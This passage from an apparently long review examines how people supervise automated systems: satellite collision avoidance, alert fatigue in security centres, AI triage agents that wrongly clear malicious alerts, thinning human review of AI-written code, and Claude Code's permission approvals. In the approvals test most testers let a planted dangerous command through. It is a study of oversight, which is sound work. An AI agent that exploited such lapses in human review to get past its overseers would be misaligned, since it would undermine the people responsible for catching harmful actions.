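These are worst-case figures. The calculation assumes that operators lose control of every satellite at once, and it counts two satellites passing within 10 metres of each other as a possible collision, though such a pass could be harmless depending on which way their solar panels were pointing. With smaller distances based on the average size of satellites, the value for 2025 rises from 5.5 days to 23, and the value for 2018 from 164 to 701. With either set of distances, the value falls by a factor of about 30 between 2018 and 2025, so the trend is more certain than the number of days.

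A runaway chain of collisions would take decades or centuries to develop, and the clock does not measure the time until one. Thiele and colleagues compare a single major collision to an oil spill. Satellites could keep operating afterwards, but at greater risk.

The clock gives human supervisors a rough deadline for recovering from a failure that affects all operators. A three-day loss of control probably would not have led to a collision in 2018, but on the pessimistic assumptions it probably would by May 2026. A strong solar storm could create a partial version of this emergency. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of the active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days to maintain their orbits, and predicting close approaches became very difficult.

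People couldn't replace Starlink's automation until it was restored. The fleet makes more than 1,100 avoidance manoeuvres a day, and a company that doesn't normally review them won't have hundreds of trained reviewers available. People could concentrate on the most dangerous close approaches, but in a storm they would have trouble identifying them. Recovery therefore depends on restoring the automation and the tracking data quickly, or on satellites that can still avoid each other with old information.

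### Monitoring the health of a fleet

Operators also have to monitor each satellite's health. The simplest way is to check each measurement against fixed limits, as the software in Darmstadt did. Limit checks are easy to understand, but they can miss a slow decline within the permitted range, or a temperature that is normal in sunlight but not in shadow.

An anomaly detector compares new telemetry with the satellite's past telemetry. It can detect an unusual combination of measurements even if each is within its limits. But it may also flag something harmless that isn't in the past data, such as a new way of operating an instrument, so someone has to decide whether what it flags is a fault.

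Even very good checks produce many false alarms across a large fleet. Suppose each satellite sends 1,000 measurements, and each measurement raises one false alarm every three years. One satellite would raise about one a day, which an operator would hardly notice, but a fleet of 10,000 would raise more than 9,000 a day. Handling those at three minutes each would take 19 people working at all times, not counting the work on real faults.

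An operator can avoid some of this work by replacing satellites instead of diagnosing them. SpaceX removes satellites from orbit based on long-term reliability forecasts, without waiting for a critical part to fail, and accepts that many of them would never have failed. On 8 March 2026, it began removing more than 40 first-generation satellites, nearly all in service for less than five years. By contrast, when the instrument on Sentinel-1B failed in December 2021, ESA investigated the fault and tried to revive the instrument before deciding to end the mission in August 2022.

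This makes the number of satellites per operator a misleading measure of how much a person can supervise. A company with thousands of similar satellites can give each one very little attention because losing one costs it little, but an agency with a single satellite of its kind can't. The figure also depends on which part of the job it covers. The Darmstadt controller ran three telescopes, while the Sentinel team described by Schaus and colleagues handles only collision avoidance, including maintaining the software for it.

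By the end of 2024, that team had trained six people and was responsible for six satellites. At two detailed reviews per satellite per week and three hours per review, six satellites would generate 36 hours of work a week, less than one full-time job, so volume doesn't explain the ratio of one person per satellite. The team also needs enough people to answer the phone at any hour. The same six people could probably handle the reviews for twelve satellites. SpaceX gave no staff numbers in its answer about collision avoidance, so we can't calculate a comparable figure for Starlink.

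### How well do satellite operators perform?

The published records contain almost no measurements of how well operators perform. SpaceX counted manoeuvres, and ESA counted warnings, reviews and manoeuvres. Neither reported how long people took to respond, how often they dismissed a warning that later became serious, or whether they did worse at night. The US defence intelligence paper on spacecraft had to rely on research about aircraft because of the same gap. ESA requires its Sentinel analysts to pass a simulated exercise, but Schaus and colleagues don't report how accurately or quickly the analysts completed it.

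A clean safety record can't fill this gap. Suppose ESA looks after fifteen satellites, each of which makes three avoidance manoeuvres a year, and each manoeuvre avoids a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision. If the analysts missed all 45 warnings, a collision would still happen only about once in 220 years. Even if the average risk were ten times higher, it would happen about once in 22 years. An organisation could therefore have a very poor review process for decades without learning of it from a collision.

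Near misses would provide more information. ESA stores the outcomes of its conjunction assessments in a database, so it could look for cases where analysts dismissed a warning and later tracking showed the approach was dangerous. Planting simulated conjunctions in ordinary shifts, like the known errors suggested earlier for approval queues, would show whether analysts who rarely see a dangerous approach still recognise one.

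## Field studies of alarm and alert load

Researchers know more about how people handle alerts in computer security than in satellite control. Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computer networks for attacks, often around the clock. Software compares records from firewalls, servers and laptops with rules that describe suspicious activity, and raises an alert when it finds a match. An analyst decides whether the alert matters and passes serious cases to senior colleagues. These centres rarely admit outsiders, but a few have let researchers interview analysts, count alerts or test the analysts' decisions.

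### What analysts call a false alarm

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners online and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in the UK. Fourteen of the survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most detection systems overwhelming.

The 99 per cent in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who added that "we still have to look at them". Other practitioners' figures varied widely. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

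Part of the difference comes from what people count as false. Several analysts separated false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security has happened, from what one of them called benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the detector has correctly found what its rule describes, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java, including those that a company knowingly leaves outdated because its old software needs that version. Another analyst had a customer that sold a table called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

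A better detector would reduce false alarms, but recognising a trigger as benign often requires facts about the organisation that the detector lacks. Analysts may lack them too. At one centre, analysts investigating a surge of unusual traffic asked the network team, who sat next to them and knew nothing about it. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling either team.

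Five of the seven centres belonged to companies that monitor other organisations' networks. These analysts know only what their customers choose to share, and some can't see a customer's network diagrams because the diagrams are classified. An engineer at one of the companies said that most analysts are afraid not to report a doubtful alarm, so they pass on a lot of them to be safe. This moves some of the work to the customer.

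Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers and interviewed several of them together at one centre, so some may have been reluctant to criticise their employer. The interviews are good evidence of what analysts mean by a false alarm, but finding out how common each kind of false alarm is requires examining the alerts themselves.

### Four years of alerts at one centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The centre's network monitoring software produced the alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. The centre's nine-person security team protects a network with more than 17,000 active users.

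The software raised about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. The centre improved its rules between the two periods, but the earlier figure also includes an unusual wave of scanning by infected computers worldwide. Two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers work out the reasons for alerts in the later period.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
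|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

The share of benign triggers is a minimum, because the researchers counted only alerts with clear evidence of a harmless cause. Many of these alerts came from security tests the centre had arranged with outside firms and from faults in its logging system. The unknown alerts could include attacks that nobody noticed, so the true share of alerts from successful attacks may be higher than 0.01 per cent.

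In the later period, the centre automatically blocked the addresses behind 45 per cent of the alerts, which left almost 14,000 a day. Nine people who each work 1,760 hours a year provide about 43 hours of work a day. If they had done nothing but read alerts, they would have had 11 seconds for each, so they can't have investigated most alerts individually.

However, one problem can set off many alerts, so the 14,000 alerts represent a smaller number of separate problems. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a server through a badly configured database, then used the server to scan other computers and guess passwords. The published timeline of this attack lists 1,101 alerts, 1,069 of them of the same type. This break-in therefore seems to account for nearly all of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks in the later period. An analyst would have needed to investigate only one or two of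 those alerts to discover the break-in.

Even an analyst who read every alert correctly would have missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the four years, because they were undetectable from the network alerts.

Yang and colleagues also examined incident reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. For about 90 of these attacks, the reports gave the hour when the attack began or when the team discovered it. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning. Mondays had the most discoveries and Sundays the fewest. The centre is always staffed, but fewer people work at night. Tired night staff might miss more attacks, but the pattern could also arise because the users and administrators who notice odd behaviour mostly work during the day.

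Successful attacks took the team far more work. The 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates took an average of 53 days to investigate, and most attacks needed at least two analysts. Because a few very long tasks can hold up a whole queue, a centre staffed for its usual harmless alerts may fall behind when it finds a real attack.

### How long an alert takes

Counts from different centres are hard to compare because one centre may count every message from every tool, while another counts only the tickets that analysts open after software has combined related messages. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45 per cent of respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large companies received more than 100,000 and had fewer than 20 analysts.

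*SherAgent* (2026) describes a centre that received thousands of raw alerts a day, hundreds of which still needed a person after filtering. Its analysts took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate each serious alert. If 300 alerts a day took 15 minutes each, the work would take 75 hours, enough to keep three people busy around the clock.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts using an AI assistant closed 108 tickets, taking a median of 11.5 minutes per ticket. The middle half took between 7 and 28 minutes. Among the three analysts who closed enough tickets to compare, the median ranged from 7.6 to 20.6 minutes. These times run from opening a ticket to closing it, so they include interruptions, and one ticket stayed open for about five days. Even so, the three minutes per alert in the earlier calculations looks too short for an alert that needs a proper investigation.

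Few centres measure how long analysts spend working on alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the cost of using AI in security operations, found no standard benchmark for either alert volume or analysts' effort. Most published handling times measure how long a case stays open, which can be far longer than the time staff spend on it. A case may wait six hours for ten minutes of work. In its model, the paper uses 10 minutes for a minor alert, 30 for a moderate one and 60 for a serious one. Its authors based these values on their own experience and checked them with senior practitioners.

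In the model's example, a centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, and software removes every harmless one, leaving about 208 for analysts. Handling those would take 69 hours of work a day, or roughly three people on duty at all times. If all 1,000 reached the analysts, the work would take 227 hours a day, or between nine and ten people on duty at all times. The staffing estimate therefore depends mostly on how well the software filters out harmless alerts, which no real software does perfectly.

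### Why vendors' surveys are weak evidence

Many published alert counts come from companies that sell security products. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* covers a survey by Vectra, which sells threat-detection tools. The hundreds of professionals surveyed blamed false alarms from their existing tools for burnout and missed threats. Stamus Networks' *What the 2025 SANS Detection & Response Survey Reveals* uses survey results about worsening false alarms to promote a network-detection company. Research papers then repeat vendors' figures, including several of the volume estimates in *From Hype to ROI*.

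A company selling a remedy for too many alerts has a reason to ask about the problem in a way that makes it look large, though this commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong. People who are fed up with alerts may also be more likely to respond, and respondents have to estimate from memory. People can be poor at this, as Skitka's participants were when they underrated their aid.

The survey questions may also fail to measure workload. Security Magazine reported that 79 per cent of respondents to a 2022 survey had more than 500 cloud security alerts open each day. A team could have 500 open alerts because 500 arrive each day and stay open for one day, or because 50 arrive each day and stay open for ten. The second team receives a tenth as many alerts and may just be slow to close them. A survey also can't easily establish how many alerts were false, because respondents may or may not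 count benign triggers as false.

### How often analysts are right

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts on alarms from their own centre in Europe. Each analyst decided whether each of six alarms indicated a real security problem, then explained why in their own words. The cases included a scheduled security scan, an unstable Wi-Fi connection and an infected file that software had already isolated.

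The analysts made the right decision in about 60 of 72 cases (83 per cent), but only 39 per cent of their explanations identified the actual cause. Experience and confidence were poor predictors of who would explain a case correctly. Some analysts complained of missing information, although they had the tools to find it.

A correct decision made for the wrong reason can lead to mistakes later. An analyst who dismisses network scans because they are usually harmless will be right most of the time, but will also dismiss an attacker's scan that they would have caught by checking whether it came from the company's own security server. But experienced people can recognise a familiar pattern without being able to explain it, so some analysts who gave poor explanations may still have judged soundly.

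The 83 per cent figure counts both missed threats and false alarms that analysts took seriously, and a sample of 12 people at one centre can't establish a rate for the profession. The analysts also knew they were being tested and had only six cases to consider. They would see many more alerts and far fewer real attacks during a normal shift, which probably makes misses more likely, as it did in the low-prevalence experiments.

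*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate security incidents, includes an approximate human baseline in which experienced analysts detect 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. This baseline is weaker evidence than a direct test of analysts. In the earlier example of a detector that raised 1,009 alerts, 9 of them real, analysts who performed at these rates would pass about 8 real attacks and between 200 and 300 false alarms to their senior colleagues. At least 96 per cent of the cases those colleagues received would still be false.

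### Is it negligent to ignore an alert?

In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card details. Target's $1.6 million detection system found the malware. Analysts in Bangalore saw the alarm and passed it to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues note that most security centres avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

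The analysts in Minneapolis didn't know what would follow when they ignored the alarm, though ignoring it looks negligent in hindsight. They may have received many similar alarms that came to nothing. Whether they acted reasonably depends on how likely such an alarm was to be real, how much effort checking it would have taken, and how much damage a check could have prevented.

Nobody could reasonably expect the Illinois centre's analysts to investigate every alert. By a rough calculation, 13,764 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take about 2,300 hours, or 96 analysts on duty at all times. At $59 an hour, the figure *From Hype to ROI* uses for a junior analyst, this would cost about $50 million a year. Seven successful attacks were visible in the alerts over about four years, or roughly two a year. Even if each would have cost $10 million, close to the same paper's average for an American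 data breach, and an early check would have prevented the entire loss, investigating every alert would save only about $20 million a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At three minutes per alert, the review would cost about $15 million and appear worthwhile. But a break-in at a research centre probably costs much less than the average reported breach, and the centre would discover many attacks anyway from other tools or its users. It seems reasonable for such a centre to leave most alerts unread.

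That doesn't excuse ignoring every alert. An alarm should normally be more likely to be real if a colleague has already examined it and passed it on, or if alarms of its type are seldom wrong. The Minneapolis team therefore had more reason to investigate than the Bangalore team did, unless most of Bangalore's referrals were also false. A centre can check how reliable its alerts and referrals are by recording how often each type of alert, and each team's referrals, turn out to be real.

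Managers share the responsibility because they decide which alerts people receive and how many people there are to read them. Some centres judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. If managers require analysts to read 14,000 alerts a day but provide only 43 hours of staff time, analysts have about 11 seconds per alert, and the requirement mainly serves to make them take the blame for missed alerts.

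People use the term "alert fatigue" for both exhaustion and a learned habit of ignoring alerts. Exhausted analysts need rest, but analysts who have learned that an alarm is usually false need evidence that it has become more reliable. Many analysts describe something like the learned habit that Axelsson predicted. But the Illinois logs can't show whether analysts paid less attention as harmless alerts piled up, because they record which alerts the software raised, not which ones people opened.

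### Cutting alerts without missing attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) evaluates automated screening by both the share of all alerts that still go to an analyst and the share of attack alerts that the software wrongly dismisses. It uses both measures because software can lower the first simply by dismissing more alerts, and software that dismissed every alert would miss every attack.

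The automatic blocking in Illinois removed nearly half of the alerts from the analysts' workload, but about 39 per cent of the alerts it handled had harmless causes. The most persistent apparent attacker was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up outside the network to test the blocking system. Nobody had documented it, and it triggered blocks on 573 days.

Merging related alerts caused a different problem. When an attacker scanned 200 computers, the monitoring software recorded one alert instead of 200, but left out the list of computers. As a result, only 52 per cent of the alerts in the later period identified a target. The researchers could recover many of the missing targets by searching detailed connection records, but the centre deletes these records after two years because they take up so much space. Merging saves time for the analyst who first reads an alert, but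 can make the later investigation harder. Software could avoid most of this loss by storing the full list of computers with the merged alert.

The Illinois data include only 11 successful attacks in four years, too few to show whether these changes helped or harmed detection. Larger collections of labelled alerts allow a clearer test. *CT0* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model ranked about 47,000 groups of alerts, 1.6 million alerts in all, so that analysts would review roughly the top quarter of the groups. The groups it selected included only 6 per cent of those linked to attacks. Random selection would have found about 25 per cent, and ranking the groups by their number of alerts found 42 per cent.

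The model received little more than the type of each alert and a rough count, so its failure doesn't mean that all screening will fail. But it shows that an organisation should test a filter on known attacks before relying on it. Such tests are less common than they should be. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of screening methods, grades the evidence for each and includes some that researchers have tried only in simulations. Researchers tested another method on real alert records, but only from a single organisation.

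Benign triggers are easier to deal with, because one explanation from someone who knows the organisation is often enough. If the network team tells the security team about a new scanner, the analysts can exclude its alerts instead of investigating them every day. The exclusion should cover only the scanner's expected behaviour, since an attacker who took over the scanner could otherwise use it without raising an alarm. Somebody also has to remove the exclusion when the scanner is retired.

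### Fewer routine tasks, but still tired

Cutting alerts doesn't necessarily give people rest. A team of astronomers and physicists found this when they ran an automated search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time from collisions between black holes or neutron stars. *GstLAL O4 Online Results* (Adhicary, Baral and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's software, which searched data from several detectors between May 2023 and November 2025. The software posted possible signals in a median of 15.8 seconds, faster than any person could have, so that other astronomers could quickly point telescopes at the source.

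An experienced leader, a second responder and a trainee were on duty each week to keep the software running and check its most significant findings. The software contributed to 250 plausible detections, or about two a week, which was a manageable number. The responders also had to deal with stalled programs, broken connections and failing computers, and alerts about these could come at night.

During the search, the team built a tool called Sherlog to automate routine work. Each day it looked for failures that had raised no alarm and sent the responders a summary. It also diagnosed familiar faults as they occurred and shut the analysis down before scheduled maintenance. The responders no longer had to read the logs themselves to find these problems.

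Fatigue was still a recurring concern. Adhicary and colleagues attribute it to irregular shifts, night work and the sustained attention the system required, and write that constant monitoring was tiring even in quiet periods. Responders also had to keep track of several versions of the analysis running at once. The faults that Sherlog couldn't handle tended to be unfamiliar and to involve several systems, much like the leftover tasks Bainbridge described. Responders sometimes disagreed about how urgent a problem was, which delayed the response.

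This is the team's own account, and it gives no measurements of fatigue before and after Sherlog. The tool may have made the work much less tiring without making it easy. The account suggests that counting alerts would miss part of the burden, because someone who receives two alerts in a night has little work to do but has to stay within reach of a computer and may be woken twice.

The team had more success changing how it divided the work. Responders found permanent fixes for faults faster when one named person took charge, with fewer shift duties in the meantime, than when everyone shared the responsibility. Less social loafing could explain part of this. The named person also had uninterrupted time to find the cause, which someone answering alerts all week rarely gets.

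## Field studies of people reviewing the work of AI systems

In some security centres, software now investigates alerts before an analyst sees them. It searches the logs, decides whether an alert looks like an attack and writes down its reasons. The analyst then checks the conclusion. Programmers do a similar job when they accept or reject code written by an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps by itself.

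People then read fewer raw events and more reasoning written by software. In the earlier example, investigating 300 alerts a day took 75 hours of work. If software writes a report on every alert and an analyst reads each report in three minutes, the work falls to 15 hours. But in three minutes the analyst can only judge whether the report makes sense. To check whether the software missed something, the analyst has to search the logs again, which uses up much of the time saved.

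### What analysts asked a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier arrangement, in which analysts investigated incidents themselves and asked a language model for help. It covers 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks round the clock. Over ten months from May 2023, they put 3,090 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4. About 31 per cent of the questions were about computer commands, usually what an unfamiliar one did. Another 22 per cent were requests for help with writing, such as a clearer description of an incident, and 11 per cent were about code.

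Singh and colleagues concluded that analysts used GPT-4 to understand evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also reported that the analysts preferred evidence and context for making their own decisions. The study's set-up may partly explain this preference. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company rules forbade analysts to give it confidential data, so it had little basis for judging whether an alert was an attack. Analysts might behave differently with software that processes the logs and offers a verdict.

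The analysts were volunteers, and 34 of the 45 made little use of the model, while one asked it about 600 questions. Even in the busiest months, the group asked little more than 30 questions a day. Singh and colleagues studied only the questions, so their results don't show whether the model's answers were right or whether using it helped analysts miss fewer attacks.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 security practitioners described how their worries changed as they delegated more to language models. False alarms are the usual complaint in security centres, but the practitioners became more concerned that people would miss attacks by relying too much on the model.

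### When the software clears a malicious email

A controlled trial suggests that this concern is justified. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. He recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each 25 emails to classify as malicious or harmless. One group of 52 worked without the agent. Another group of 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it labeled malicious at the front of the queue.

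The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. Each queue included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared, with an explanation suited to a similar harmless email. It also included one harmless email that the agent had supposedly flagged.

| Analysts' mistakes | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the agent flagged | 12% | 18% |
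| Missed a malicious email that the agent cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Called an email malicious that the agent rightly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Called an email malicious that the agent wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |

The agent had a clear effect only on the emails it cleared. Analysts who saw its verdicts raised far fewer false alarms about harmless emails, but missed nearly three times as many of the malicious ones. They didn't simply accept the agent's word that an email was malicious, and spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 minutes for analysts without the agent. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but minutes seems to be the intended unit.) This pattern of errors resembles the complacency in Skitka's simulator, but here it was concentrated on emails the agent had cleared.

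Microsoft makes the agent and employs Bono. Its product closes the emails that the agent clears without showing them to an analyst. Under this arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the group without the agent, assuming that the agent made no mistakes. With the invented mistakes and a higher share of malicious emails, the ratio was 3.1. Most of the gain came from not reading the cleared emails. Bono argued that skipping them loses little protection, because analysts tend to agree with the agent about those emails.

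His figures support this only in part, since analysts still caught 54 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent flags 96 of these along with 24 harmless ones. If analysts read only the flagged emails, they and the agent would together miss about 36 malicious ones. Reading all 1,000 would reduce that to about 23, close to the 25 that analysts would miss without the agent.

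Reading the 880 cleared emails would take about 26 hours, or two hours for each extra malicious email found, and would also produce about 120 false alarms. An organisation could reasonably decide against that, but it would be accepting more missed attacks in return for the time saved. With the agent's invented mistakes, analysts who read only flagged emails found 70 per cent of the malicious ones, compared with 79 per cent without the agent. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real one.

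Each analyst saw only one malicious email that the agent had cleared, so the 46 per cent figure is rough. It may also be too low for the agent's real mistakes. The agent had originally classified all of these emails as malicious, and an email that it actually misclassified might be harder for people to judge as well.

An earlier Microsoft trial tested a more general assistant on 149 novice analysts. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, they worked about 26 per cent faster and were 7 per cent more accurate, but nobody has independently repeated the trial, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

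### What the software misses before anyone looks

An analyst who reads only the alerts that software passes on never sees the attack alerts it dismisses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common methods of investigating alerts with a language model, using 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, including 225 caused by an attack. The five methods dismissed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts. A new design, in which separate agents challenge and judge each proposed verdict, dismissed 3 per cent of the attack alerts and sent 18 per cent of all alerts to analysts.

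The five methods often failed in a way that a reviewer could easily miss. When the model's searches found no related activity, four of the methods dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. "No related activity found" sounds reassuring, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the model searched in the right place. Asking the model to review its own verdicts made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong.

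However, the attacks should have been easy to catch. Two types of alert made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and none of the harmless alerts were of either type. A rule that forwarded every alert of those two types would have missed five attack alerts, while the new design missed seven. The test is therefore useful for showing how these methods go wrong, but not for predicting how the new design would do with less obvious attacks.

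The agent tested in *SIR-Bench* did much better, missing 14 of 475 real attacks, though it raised false alarms in 85 of 319 harmless cases. Across these tests, miss rates ranged from 3 to 70 per cent.

A security centre can measure its miss rate only if it has a reliable record of which alerts were attacks. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one system that learns to imitate analysts' past decisions and, according to its developers, misses few attacks. Such a system could also learn the analysts' mistakes, and a test that treated their past decisions as correct would not reveal those mistakes.

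### Twice as much code to review

Programmers normally submit changes as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the program. This leaves a record of who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer by using AI.

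Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of the increase had other causes, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

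| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept reviewing carefully, commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. But because the total number of pull requests had tripled, about nine times as many as before received no human review. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts a similar response to a growing queue.

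The company also routed many changes around human reviewers, which shortened the overall wait but did not speed up careful review. In 2026, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a written comment took more than about 73 hours from start to finish, up from 63 hours before the increase.

A reviewer who approves code without commenting may have read it and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those written with AI received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging, so reviewers weren't more lenient towards them. Review seems to have become less thorough because there was more to review.

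*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests written without AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those written with it. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for pull requests with AI and 46 per cent for the others. Part of this fall could be due to wordier code, which would spread the same number of comments over more lines.

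The evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from people. They were also merged faster, perhaps because people gave the agents smaller and better-defined tasks.

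### Why a flat revert rate doesn't prove that review stayed careful

Developers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, even though people were reviewing less. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers treated as essentially flat. They took these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warned that the figures could miss defects.

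The merge rate reveals little, because it is also high when reviewers approve everything. The revert rate is more informative, but a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and nobody reverts code just because it will be hard to maintain.

Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, although many of the fixes may have been for old bugs. He et al. checked whether developers had to fix their own AI-written code soon after merging it. These developers submitted more fixes in the following week, but their submissions of new features rose by about the same amount. The check didn't count fixes by other people or problems that took longer to appear.

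Even if review became much less careful, the revert rate might barely change. Suppose developers revert 200 of every 10,000 changes, but only 20 of those reverts are for mistakes that a careful reviewer would have caught. The rest have other causes, such as changed plans and faults that appear only in use. If careless review doubled those 20 reverts to 40, the revert rate would rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, a difference that ordinary variation could easily hide.

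A better test would be to have experts review random samples of approved changes from before and after the increase, without knowing which period each change came from. If the later sample contained more mistakes that a reviewer should have caught, review had become less effective, regardless of whether reverts increased.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Coding agents may also ask for permission while they work. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic warns that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, it replaced this default with an automatic check for many customers. The following figures come from Anthropic's own data, and it published most of them to justify that change.

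According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of individual requests but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. This suggests that people do read some of what the agent shows them, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, cites Anthropic research in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Growing trust could explain this, but some users may have changed a default setting they found annoying, and others who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

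We would expect a high approval rate if nearly all the requests were good, but also if users weren't reading them. In the invented example below, three reviewers each receive 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 210 | 97% |
| Mostly inattentive | 14 | 286 | 97% |
| Rejecting at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |

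To tell these reviewers apart, a company has to know which requests were harmful. It could have experts examine a random sample of approved requests, or plant harmful ones. Response times would reveal some reviewers who didn't read the requests, since somebody who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it. But somebody who takes a minute may have been doing something else.

For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Requiring human approval as well would have stopped only six more commands.

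Early in a session, testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they caught about 5 per cent. This looks like the habit Anthropic warns about. However, testers who approve quickly may also get through more requests, so the least careful testers could make up a larger share of the group behind the later figure.

The testers knew they were in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. Developers working on their own code might be more careful, and their detection rate could be well above 13.6 per cent. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a 97 per cent approval rate as evidence of careful review. Reading 200 requests a day at 15 seconds each would also take 50 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands.

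### How many agents one person supervises

Evidence on how many agents one person runs is mostly anecdotal. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks in when he needs to. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he goes back to approving its work step by step. Anthropic says the automatic check is the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company, but doesn't say how many agents its employees typically run.

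Under the fan-out formula, a person who spends five minutes on each check-in can run four agents only if each agent works for 15 minutes without help. This is impossible if an agent stops every minute to ask for permission. Removing these requests lets one person run more agents but doesn't help them understand what each agent has done.

More agents also produce more work for reviewers. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automatic check submit about 25 per cent more pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives separate figures for "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once. People reviewed less than 30 per cent of fleet operators' pull requests, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024. These developers already received less review than others before coding agents were common, so the number of agents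 can't fully explain the low rate.

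## Investigations of failures in supervised networks

Field studies mostly cover ordinary working days, but after a serious failure, investigators can often establish what was on an operator's screen, who called and how much time remained, because control rooms record their calls and computers log events to the second. Supervision failed in quite different ways during two blackouts, a dangerous approach between satellites, and a power cut in which a fleet of driverless cars stopped.

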